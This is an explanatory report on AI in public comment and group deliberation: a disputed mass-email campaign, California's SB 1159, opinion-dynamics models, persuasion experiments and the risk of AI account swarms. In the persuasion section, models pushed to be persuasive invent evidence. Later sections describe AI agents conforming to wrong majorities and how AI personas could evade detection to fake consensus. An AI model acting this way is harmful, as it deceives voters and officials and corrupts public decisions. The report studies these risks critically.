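The five replies are weak evidence of how many of the 20,000 emails were sent without the named sender's knowledge. Three denials out of five are compatible with a true share anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. They may not have been, since someone who finds a stranger's letter under their own name has more reason to answer than someone who remembers sending an email. If everyone who didn't reply had sent their email, the three denials would be 1.7% of the people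 contacted, which corresponds to about 350 of the 20,000 emails. A hundred replies would have given an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points, if those who answered resembled the rest. To get that many at the same response rate, the district would have had to contact about 3,400 people.

### What remains unknown

Nobody has established whether AI wrote any of the emails. The Los Angeles Times called them the product of an AI-powered platform but acknowledged that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. The headline in Government Technology goes well beyond the newspaper's account. Clevinger has since denied using AI tools in this campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers them to clients for personalising messages. The company also denies sending any email without consent. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that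 the district never concluded that the comments were AI-generated.

Later accounts are often more definite. A coalition of California local governments wrote to state legislators that a consultant had used AI tools to generate the emails and that "many" of the people contacted had denied involvement. The district's check had found three people who denied it.

It is also unclear who paid for the emails. Klink, a partner at the lobbying firm California Strategies, didn't answer the Times's questions about this. The firm's clients include Sempra, the parent company of Southern California Gas. The gas company opposed the rules publicly and, with its allies, urged mayors and other officials to do the same. It had an obvious motive, but no public record shows that it or Sempra funded the emails. California Strategies has more than a hundred clients, and several of them have an interest in the rules.

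The effect on the vote is even harder to determine. People inside the agency told the Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink made the same claim, though consultants have a commercial reason to say their campaigns work. Neither the Times nor Takemura quotes a board member who attributes a vote to the emails. If a tie would have defeated the rules, two of the seven opponents would have had to switch their votes for the rules to pass.

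The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if it penalised gas appliances, and a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's gas ban two years earlier. About 250 people attended the meeting in person or online, and many of the opponents were worried about the cost. Klink argues that the district had explained those costs badly, and that the campaign informed residents and made it easy for them to write. He adds that almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. Supporters had sent thousands of comments too, according to a Sierra Club press release in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney*.

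The campaign could therefore have distorted the decision or just added false signatures to an opposition that would have won anyway. In February 2026, environmental groups asked the state attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that state lawmakers followed in March with a letter that also went to three other district attorneys. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura's article appeared that month, and none is publicly known to have begun since.

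People elsewhere have made similar complaints. Takemura describes ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area who denied sending emails against air quality rules. The emails came from a campaign run by Speak4, another company that advertises AI tools. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails from another CiviClick campaign, which supported a gas pipeline, and learned that the supposed senders hadn't written them. Regulators in Ohio have done little about apparently fake comments on energy projects, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026). In most of these cases, too, the evidence that somebody misused people's names is much stronger than the evidence that AI wrote the text.

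### California's new law

The heater vote helped prompt a California law, SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records final votes of 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) excludes AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in state laws on open meetings, public records, rulemaking and environmental review. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

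People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send far more of them than a person ordinarily would. Legislators added this exception partly to protect people with disabilities, for whom AI may be the easiest way to take part.

The definition of a person may change little, since no agency was treating AI systems as people, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The ban on false representation would do more, but it applies only if someone used AI. If Clevinger's account of the heater campaign is right, the ban would not have covered it, even if every email was forged. Prosecutors would have had to rely on laws against fraud or identity theft. California's older law on bots probably wouldn't have helped either, because its political part covers attempts to influence votes in an election, not a board's vote on a rule.

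Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that officials have no reliable way to tell whether AI wrote a comment. Checking could mean questioning the sender, although the state's open meetings law lets people comment anonymously. An official could also dismiss an unwelcome comment by calling it AI-generated. The law allows agencies to use detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide. As the committee describes them, those tools cover images, audio and video, so they would be little help in checking 20,000 emails.

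According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the House of Representatives passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act in 2024, which would have required agencies to verify that a person had submitted each electronic comment. It did not become law. Such a check would stop software from submitting comments by itself, but one employee could still send a thousand comments under other people's names unless the check also confirmed the sender's identity. A proof of personhood, which limits each person to one account, would address this but make commenting less private and less convenient.

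### What a count of comments measured

Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that public comment depends on some effort, because effort shows officials what people care about. Suppose, for example, that a rule affects 100,000 people and writing to the agency takes an hour. If the rule is very unpopular, 1% of them write, and if most people find it acceptable, 0.1% do. The agency gets 1,000 letters in the first case and 100 in the second, so it can easily tell them apart. If a campaign adds 20,000 letters in either case, the totals are 21,000 and 20,100, and the agency can learn almost nothing about public opinion from the count.

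Comment counts were already a poor guide to public opinion before language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on its net neutrality rules, about 18 million of them fake. One college student submitted millions. Broadband companies paid for more than 8 million others, many in the names of real people, including some who had died, according to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process*.

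Even the official count of comments could be wrong. Until September 2026, the form on regulations.gov, the main federal website for comments, let senders state how many people a comment represented and added that number to the total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe a test that raised one count from 310 to over a million. They also found a maintenance order for a single aircraft model that listed 656,575 comments received and four posted. Reporters had cited a count of about 500,000 comments as a measure of public interest in a proposed rule about federal grants, when the agency had posted fewer than 165,000.

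Much of the growth in comments also came before AI could have caused it. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that comments on regulations.gov averaged about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. Most of these comments were on a few rules that attract organised campaigns. A high count usually meant that somebody had organised a campaign, which is some evidence of concern, since campaigns need supporters or money.

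Officials could once tell campaign letters from individual ones by their wording. Thousands of identical letters were easy to recognise, and the Environmental Protection Agency still posts one copy to represent them all. A letter with its own wording suggested that someone had sat down to write it. Language models remove that clue because they can make every letter in a campaign different. CiviClick's website, for example, promotes custom letters in place of repetitive ones. This also affects honest campaigns. A resident who answers a few questions and approves a personalised letter holds a real opinion, but the letter no longer shows how much effort the resident put into it.

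### What agencies can still learn

Federal agencies have no legal duty to weigh the number of comments. Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments in federal jobs, point out that what matters under the Administrative Procedure Act is the arguments, and that a few substantive comments are often more useful than all the others. An agency can check many of those arguments whoever wrote them. If a comment on the heater rules said that houses built before 1970 would need new wiring at $3,000 each, the district could call some electricians to find out, whether the comment came from a resident, a gas company or a language model.

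Comments about personal experience are different. A letter from a mother whose son's asthma gets worse on smoggy days is evidence only if she and her son exist. An agency could verify only the senders of such comments, which would discourage fewer people from writing than verifying everyone would.

A random survey measures public opinion much better than any count of comments. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would have measured support for the heater rules to within about three percentage points, if most of those chosen had answered, and no number of emails could have changed the result. Many people would have known nothing about the rules, and a survey counts a mild preference the same as a strong one. But a survey would have cost very little compared with the billions of dollars at stake in the district's decision.

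AI may improve the information in comments. *The Role of Technology in Public Participation in the Regulatory Process*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, describes an event where participants noted that companies and advocacy groups have the knowledge and staff to write comments that agencies take seriously, while most people don't. A model can help a tenant find the relevant paragraph of a draft rule and explain what is wrong with it. Participants also warned that agencies may be reluctant to change much once they have published a draft. Better comments would then have little effect unless people could send them earlier, while the agency was still developing its options.

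Agencies can also use AI to read public comments. Schneier on Security's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* suggests that it could pick out distinctive comments that a tired official might miss after thousands of pages. If the official reads those comments in full, a mistake by the model wastes some time or leaves out a good point. If the official reads only the model's summary, campaigns have a reason to write for the model, as Hall did with his shareholder proposals.

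## How AI members change a group discussion

An AI system in a meeting can restate its view in every round and answer objections as they come up, whereas a written comment reaches the committee only once. How much this sways the group depends on how much weight people give the AI and how firmly they hold their initial opinions. In experiments, AI agents have influenced people most when the agents agreed with each other and the question was factual. In one online discussion, AI members also led people to raise a wider range of ideas.

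### Repeated averaging

In 1974, the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the simplest model of a discussion. Each member's opinion is a number, such as their preferred budget. In each round, every member replaces their number with a weighted average of everyone's numbers from the round before. If everyone is willing to move, the group normally settles on one number between its lowest and highest starting opinions.

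A single member who never changes its answer can pull the rest of the group most of the way towards it. Suppose an AI member gives the same number in every round, and each person gives that number a weight of 5% and divides the other 95% equally among the people, including themselves. In each round the people's average moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the AI's number, so after t rounds it has covered 1 − 0.95ᵗ of the original distance. If the people's average starts at 100 and the AI's number is 200, the average reaches 187 after 40 rounds, which is 87% of the distance.

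Most people don't abandon their first opinions so easily. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model adds a fixed weight on the opinion each member started with. Suppose each person gives 20% to their own first opinion, 5% to the AI and 75% to the people's current average. If x₀ is the people's first average, a is the AI's number and x is the average at which they stop moving, then

x = 0.2x₀ + 0.05a + 0.75x, so x = 0.8x₀ + 0.2a.

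The group's opinion stops moving at 120, 20% of the way to the AI's position, however long the discussion lasts. In general, if members put weight w on the AI and weight s on their first opinions, the group moves w/(w + s) of the way.

| Rounds | Distance covered with no weight on first opinions | Distance covered with 20% weight on first opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 15% |
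| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 40 | 87% | 20% |

Attachment to first opinions therefore matters most in long discussions. It also protects less well against several copies of the same AI. If three AI members name the same number and each gets 5% of the weight, the group moves 15/35, or 43%, of the way to that number and stops. An equally stubborn person on the other side is a better defence. If one member never moves from 0, another with the same weight never moves from 200, and nobody else is attached to a first opinion, the rest end up at 100.

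Repeated averaging can also waste information when the number being estimated has a right answer. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the error of the final estimate depends on how much each starting opinion contributes to it. Suppose eight people and an AI start with independent and equally accurate estimates. A plain average uses all nine equally. After 40 rounds in which people give no weight to their first opinions, the AI's estimate makes up 87% of the people's average, which is then only as accurate as a plain average of 1.3 independent estimates. If people keep 20% weight on their first opinions, the equivalent is 8.3 estimates. Moving towards the AI's estimate would still help if it were much more accurate than the people's.

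Recent tests of these models mostly used groups with only AI agents. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that agents running on DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 followed both models closely, while agents running on Mistral Large fitted them poorly. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fitted well across several LLM families and used it to show how one stubborn agent can steer the rest. The weights above are only illustrations for groups that include people.

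### A game about describing a shape

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the share of AI members in groups of 24. Everyone in a group saw the same abstract figure, made of seven flat pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random, and both partners described the figure in one English sentence. They then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. Higher scores earned people more money, up to 100 yuan in total. People knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

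Agreement in the table is the average similarity between members' sentences in the last round, where 1 would mean that all the sentences had the same meaning:

| AI members | Share of the group | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 8 | 33% | 0.53 |
| 12 | 50% | 0.59 |
| 18 | 75% | 0.73 |

With three AI members, the group agreed slightly more than the all-human group did, and the AI members seem to have moved towards the people's wording. With eight or more, people moved towards the AI members' wording more than the reverse. In the groups with eight and twelve AI members, neither side moved far enough to produce a shared description. With 18, agreement recovered, but around the AI members' wording. The group with three AI members used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from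 0 to 1 for comparisons with real things, the group with three scored 0.80 and the group with 18 scored 0.05.

When AI members made up one third of the group, they scored 61% for influence on its final vocabulary. The score adjusts for their number, so 50% means that an AI member contributed as much as a person. At 61%, AI members used the words the group later kept about one and a half times as often per head as people did, in the rounds when those words first appeared. Without the adjustment, their share would be roughly 44%, still more than their one-third share of the group. They had less influence on the underlying ideas, scoring about 36%, but that score reached 100% in the group with 18 AI members.

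Chen and colleagues attribute this influence to the AI members' sentences, which were already much alike before the first round and changed less than people's sentences did. A person who met a new partner each round therefore kept seeing similar wording from apparently separate sources. As with the voting blocs described earlier, the AI members didn't have to coordinate to have this effect.

Three further groups, each with eight AI members and 16 people, tested this explanation. When the AI members were instructed to keep their own wording, agreement fell by another 10%, to about 0.48, and the ratio of their influence on ideas to their influence on words rose from 0.60 to 1.30. When they were instructed to copy their partners, agreement hardly changed and the ratio fell to 0.34. Stubbornness seems to have given the AI members more influence on the ideas while making it harder for the group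 to agree. The Friedkin–Johnsen model also predicts lasting disagreement when members on both sides hold on to their first opinions.

In the third of these groups, Chen and colleagues replaced the AI model with a smaller one from the same family, and agreement rose to 0.73. The smaller model didn't describe the figure consistently from round to round, so the people converged among themselves. More capable models might therefore have more influence. The larger model in this experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, is well behind the best models of late 2026.

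People were less satisfied when the AI members led. They agreed less with the final description in the group with 18 AI members than in the group with three. In most groups, they were also less willing to adopt a sentence they thought an AI had written. This reluctance was absent in the group with 18 AI members, but that group had only six people.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had only one group for each share of AI members. Members of a group influence each other, so a group of 24 provides much less evidence than 24 separate people would. Two all-human groups might easily differ by the 0.05 that separates the first two rows of the table, and the second row depends on only three AI members. The drop in the middle is better supported because it appears in the groups with eight and twelve AI members and again in both groups with altered instructions.

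The task also had little in common with a political decision, because participants had no reason to care whether the figure was a rabbit and were paid for matching their partners. They came from universities in China and wrote in English, which may have made them more likely to copy a fluent partner's wording.

### United AI agents and a lone dissenter

*Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on opinions that people could care about. Each of 127 people joined a group chat with three AI agents running on GPT-4o. They judged one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value statement, such as one about whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip. They marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and again after each of four rounds of messages.

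For 41 of the people, all three agents argued against their opinion. For 43, one agent opposed them and two supported them. The other 43 also began with one opponent, but the two supporters changed sides in the third and fourth rounds.

On factual statements, people's opinions moved by about 24 points on average, and they moved most when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. By the last round, these people had moved three quarters of a standard deviation more than people facing one opposing agent. On value statements, opinions moved by only about 11 points, and the number of opposing agents made no measurable difference.

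These figures count movement in either direction. Once Lee and Lee took direction into account, the three arrangements didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that a united AI majority wins more people over. Some people moved away from the agents' position. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, describes participants who checked the agents' claims and became surer of their first opinion. Others suspected a coordinated campaign when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, and resisted changing their minds.

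Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured more directly what a dissenting AI does. People predicted a stranger's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers and could change their answer. The advisers were simple prediction programs, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. The table covers the 89 people who had three advisers:

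| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer against three wrong advisers | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Kept a right answer against two wrong advisers, with one dissenting | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Switched to the right answer when all three gave it | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Switched to the right answer when two gave it and one dissented | 46% | 31% | 37% |

A single dissenter made people two to three times as likely to keep a right answer when most of the panel was wrong, but also much less willing to accept a correction when most of the panel was right. On these figures, a dissenter improves people's final answers only if the panel's majority is right in fewer than about 50–60% of the cases where it disagrees with the person. An AI member whose job is always to object would therefore make a group less accurate if the other advisers were good.

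Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. Three advisers gave better results than one on the income and dating tasks, but five did no better than three.

Whether an AI member is contrarian or supportive also affects the discussion. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 people into teams of three for ten-minute text discussions. Some teams included one or two AI members, which the researchers revealed only afterwards. In teams of two people and one AI, independent raters scored the discussion 0.86 standard deviations lower than in all-human teams when the AI was contrarian, and 0.59 higher when it was supportive. A contrarian AI also made people feel less safe speaking up. Yet people who had argued with one contrarian AI improved more than people in all-human teams at ranking items by their usefulness for surviving a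 plane crash in the snow, a task with an expert answer.

These effects didn't depend on people knowing that a teammate was an AI. Participants could barely tell the difference, labeling AI teammates as AI 31% of the time and human teammates as AI 28% of the time.

### Opinions passed through a mixed network

In larger bodies, most members never speak to each other, and opinions spread through intermediaries. Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) modelled this spread on a small scale in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*. They arranged 25 statements in a five-by-five grid, roughly half saying that red meat causes cancer and heart disease and half denying it. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at each position read the previous statement there and the neighbouring ones, chose the one that the group would be most likely to agree with, and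 rewrote it for the next round.

One network used 200 people. Another used 100 people and filled the other 100 turns with the AI model Grok-4-Fast, and a third kind used only Grok-4-Fast. In the table, spread of opinion is a variance that starts near 1, when the two sides are almost equal, and would be 0 if everyone took the same position. Neighbour agreement is a correlation, so a higher figure means that neighbours' opinions are more alike.

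| Network | Final spread of opinion | Final neighbour agreement | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.45 | 0.13 | 1 |
| AI only | 0.36 | 0.33 | 21 |
| Half people, half AI | 0.20 | 0.61 | 1 |

The mixed network ended with the least disagreement, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The human and mixed networks were each run only once, and the gap between them is 0.25. The reported uncertainty for the AI-only networks implies that single runs typically differed from their average by about 0.3.

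Less disagreement may not be an improvement. In the mixed network, the statements denying that red meat causes disease disappeared, leaving only supportive and neutral ones. This might have brought the group closer to the medical evidence, but on a question of values the same change would have removed one side of the debate. The instructions asked participants to guess what the group would accept, which encourages convergence. When Gaubert and colleagues told the AI agents to give their own opinions instead, the final spread in AI-only networks was 0.57 rather than 0.36.

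AI members can also widen a discussion. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports on nine online discussion threads with 221 students over four days. In threads without AI, 63% of participants got no reply to anything they wrote, compared with 27% in threads with ordinary AI agents and 21% in threads with agents that played varied characters. The students' own contributions were also more varied when AI agents took part, with their average similarity falling from 0.40 to about 0.30.

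This seems to conflict with the results of the shape game, where AI members drew people towards one kind of description. The incentives probably explain much of the difference, because players in the game were paid to say the same thing as their partners and people in the discussion threads weren't. In both studies, the AI agents' contributions were less varied than human ones. In the threads, the agents helped mostly by replying, which gives people a reason to say more.

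### AI teammates who can outvote a person

When AI members also have votes, they can override people they haven't convinced. *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which two people and an AI with an equal vote ranked three English essays. A researcher secretly helped to operate the AI. People valued its opinions, but it remained a secondary member because it couldn't follow the discussion closely or build on what others had said. Current models do both much better, so this limit on their influence has probably weakened.

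Hu and colleagues had each participant design a bridge with two AI teammates, so AI held the majority. Each member had one vote on each change to the structure. According to an article republished by OAIMA, a trade association, the participants were 175 engineering students who each worked through 30 trials. The person's vote never affects the result if the two AI teammates always vote the same way as each other, but it decides the result half the time if they vote independently and at random.

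Students didn't react very negatively to losing a vote when the team's choice turned out well. But changes in their confidence weren't related to whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. This is a problem for any group that relies on its human members to notice when the AI is wrong, because someone who loses confidence after being right may not object next time.

One inaccurate AI was enough to make a team perform significantly worse. A three-member majority vote shows why. If each member is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. If one member is instead an AI that is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 77% of the time, which is worse than a person who is right 80% of the time would do alone.

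### Whether AI members follow the majority

An AI member can also be too easily swayed by other members' choices. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Giordano De Marzo and colleagues gave each of 50 AI agents one of two random letters, then repeatedly let agents choose again after seeing everyone's current choice. Groups of agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always became unanimous without being told to agree. This conformity is harmless when the options are equally good, but in a follow-up study, models that could compare the lengths of lines perfectly on their own gave wrong answers after reading that other participants had chosen them. They did so more often when those participants were described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

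Newer models also conform, within limits. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested six frontier models on choices between words. All six moved towards a group's answer when it was close in meaning to their own, but almost never towards a distant one. Instructions can increase conformity. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the instructions gave most agents a private objection to a policy but also told them to fit in. In groups of ten, the conformity rate was about 65%.

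An AI member that always joins the majority makes that majority look more reliable than it is. Suppose five people vote independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, and split three to two. The majority has a 60% chance of being right. If three AI members then join the larger side, the vote becomes six to two. Someone who assumed all eight voters were independent and equally accurate would put the chance at 84%, although the AI members added no information.

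Conforming AI members also give an advantage to whoever speaks first. If two people argue for a proposal before anyone objects, the AI members may side with them, and later speakers face a majority that two people created. Stubborn members can exploit this conformity. Dolan describes simulations in which a few agents with a fixed opinion permanently changed the position of the rest, even though the fixed agents later left.

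A group can avoid this by collecting each AI member's answer separately before the discussion starts. Agreement between AI systems is then more informative. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answering questions switched more readily when two AI advisers agreed, and their accuracy was higher in those cases. However, agreement between two copies of one model would still be little more informative than a single copy's answer.

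### What carries over to committees and assemblies

Members' first opinions probably also limit an AI's influence in committees. Committee members often have a public record on an issue, which makes it harder for them to change position, and they rarely go through 40 rounds. Citizens' assemblies may be more susceptible to this influence. Their members often arrive without a settled view and may talk over several weekends, so an AI member that always argues for the same position would have more time to persuade them and meet less resistance.

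The difference between factual and value questions also seems likely to hold. People on a board can seldom check a cost forecast themselves, and three AI members who give the same forecast may look like three confirmations. The same members would find it harder to change what people care about. In the earlier example of the five neighbours and their boiler, AI members could probably change what the neighbours believe about the price of heat pumps more easily than their dislike of burning gas. Changing their beliefs about the price could be enough to change the vote.

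The percentages from the shape game should not guide anyone's choice of how many AI members to admit. The AI members in the game gained influence by resembling each other. SKAI holds one of eight seats on its board, which matches the 12.5% at which agreement rose in the game, but the comparison means little because SKAI is the board's only AI member. A large assembly that put a copy of one model at every table would be closer to the experiment. People who changed tables would hear similar phrases everywhere and might mistake them for the assembly's own conclusions.

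The benefit of replying to neglected contributions is most likely to carry over to large online consultations, where many comments get no answer. An AI can do this as a facilitator, without being a member of the group. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), an AI that addressed the whole group led people to share more of what they knew about the best candidate for a job. But facilitation can also change the group's decision. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), AI facilitators changed how 879 people divided money between charities without bringing them measurably closer to agreement.

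None of these experiments followed a standing committee whose members know each other and are affected by its decisions. Such a committee could measure how AI members influence its votes by having the human members vote privately before the AI members speak and again at the end. Some of the change would come from the human discussion, so the committee would also have to hold comparable meetings without AI members.

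## AI persuasion and simulated majorities

AI systems can change how a group votes by giving its members reasons to change their minds, or by misleading them about what others think. Misleading them can work even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 55 of an association's 100 members oppose a higher fee and 45 support it, and one supporter runs 50 false accounts that praise the fee in the members' forum. If 11 of the opponents decide they have already lost and don't vote, the fee passes by 45 votes to 44.

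Experiments show that chatbots are good at changing people's minds. The evidence that either AI persuasion or simulated majorities have changed the result of a real vote is much weaker.

### Why information persuades

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments on AI persuasion, published in *Science* in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They collected 76,977 responses from UK adults. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a language model that argued for an assigned side, and rated it again. Across 19 models and 707 issues, the average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

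The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models instructed to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Models instructed to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to information about each person added less than half a point.

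Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points, less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also added a helper to a small open model that picked, from at least 12 possible replies, the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. Persuasive AI is therefore unlikely to remain limited to the few companies that can afford the largest models.

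The most persuasive models were also less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up produced more false claims without changing more minds. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, David Rand, a senior author, said that a model pushed to produce more evidence eventually runs out of good evidence and starts inventing it.

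Chatbots had a smaller effect on people's choice of presidential candidate. In a paper that *Nature* published on the same day, Hause Lin and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The conversations moved preferences by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that remained a month later, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) reports that opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points. The largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, plausibly because most Americans had already heard the arguments about Trump many times but few had thought much about psychedelics.

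Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning alone doesn't prevent persuasion. In all three countries in the study, the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates. Rival campaigns that used the same model might therefore get advocates of unequal quality without anyone intending it.

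### Chatbots against champion debaters

A 2026 study compared AI with skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The study also tested online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and professional canvassers:

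| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinions | Further points by which AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

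The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Limiting the AI to human length and speed cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and it then did no better than the coached debaters. A committee could apply the same limit to an AI member, but would then get less information from it.

People couldn't tell when the information was wrong. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had made things up. People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as those who heard accurate ones.

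Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A conversation the night before a vote could therefore matter much more than one months earlier.

If rival campaigns can all use the best models, their efforts may partly cancel out, but the model providers gain influence. A provider could, for example, let campaigns use its model to argue for a new airport but not against one.

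Getting people to act is different from changing their minds. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked UK adults to sign real petitions after talking to a chatbot. The conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Giving facts about the issue, one of the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. AI could therefore add many signatures to a citizens' initiative without making the proposal more popular.

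### Persuasion and manipulation

Deliberation is only useful if people can change each other's minds. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes an ideal in which people consider the evidence for a range of views and yield only to the "unforced force of the better argument". An AI system could meet this ideal by telling a citizens' panel that bypasses reduced accidents in three similar towns, provided the figures are true and the panel can check them. It would be manipulating the panel if it invented the towns or pretended to be a resident whose child died on the existing road.

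One useful test is whether an argument would still persuade listeners who knew how it was made and on whose behalf. An argument based on true accident figures passes this test, but one that relies on an invented resident fails. Selective evidence is harder to judge. Suppose the AI mentions the three towns where accidents fell but not the five where they rose. People accept this from a lawyer because they know which side the lawyer is on and the opposing lawyer will bring up the other five. If the panel believes its AI adviser is neutral and hears from nobody else, the same omission is deceptive.

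The number of claims can also be a problem, since nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. If people are swayed more by the number of claims than by their quality, the side that writes faster can win with a weaker case, even if everything both sides say is true.

Accurate arguments from an AI could also reduce distortion. The experiments can't show whether this happened, because they measured how far opinions moved but not whether those opinions moved closer to what each person would have thought after hearing all sides.

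### How false accounts could fabricate a majority

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* about swarms, which are groups of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared goal, adapt to replies, and need little human supervision. Ordinary bots are fairly easy to catch because they repeat a message. In a swarm, one account could pose as a worried nurse and another as a sarcastic student, and both could chat about football for months before mentioning a referendum.

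The argument depends on several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Models write persuasive and varied text cheaply | Well supported by experiments |
| One operator coordinates thousands of lasting identities | Forecast, based on smaller systems of AI agents |
| The accounts evade detectors that look for similar behaviour | Forecast |
| People mistake the accounts for other people | Supported by experiments with text chats |
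| People follow the majority they think they see | Supported for human groups, mixed for groups of AI agents |
| Enough people are affected to change votes or weaken institutions | Forecast |

People have a sensible reason to follow an apparent majority, because independent opinions are evidence. Suppose someone reads ten comments on a factual question, eight on one side and two on the other, and each commenter has a 60% chance of being right. If the ten are independent, the larger side has a 92% chance of being right. If one operator wrote seven of the eight and would have done so whatever the truth was, only one real comment supports that side and two oppose it, so its chance of being right falls to 40%.

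However, the united AI agents in Lee and Lee's group chats didn't reliably persuade more people than a single opponent did, and some people became suspicious because the agents sounded alike. A swarm with more varied voices might avoid that suspicion, but nobody has shown this on a real platform.

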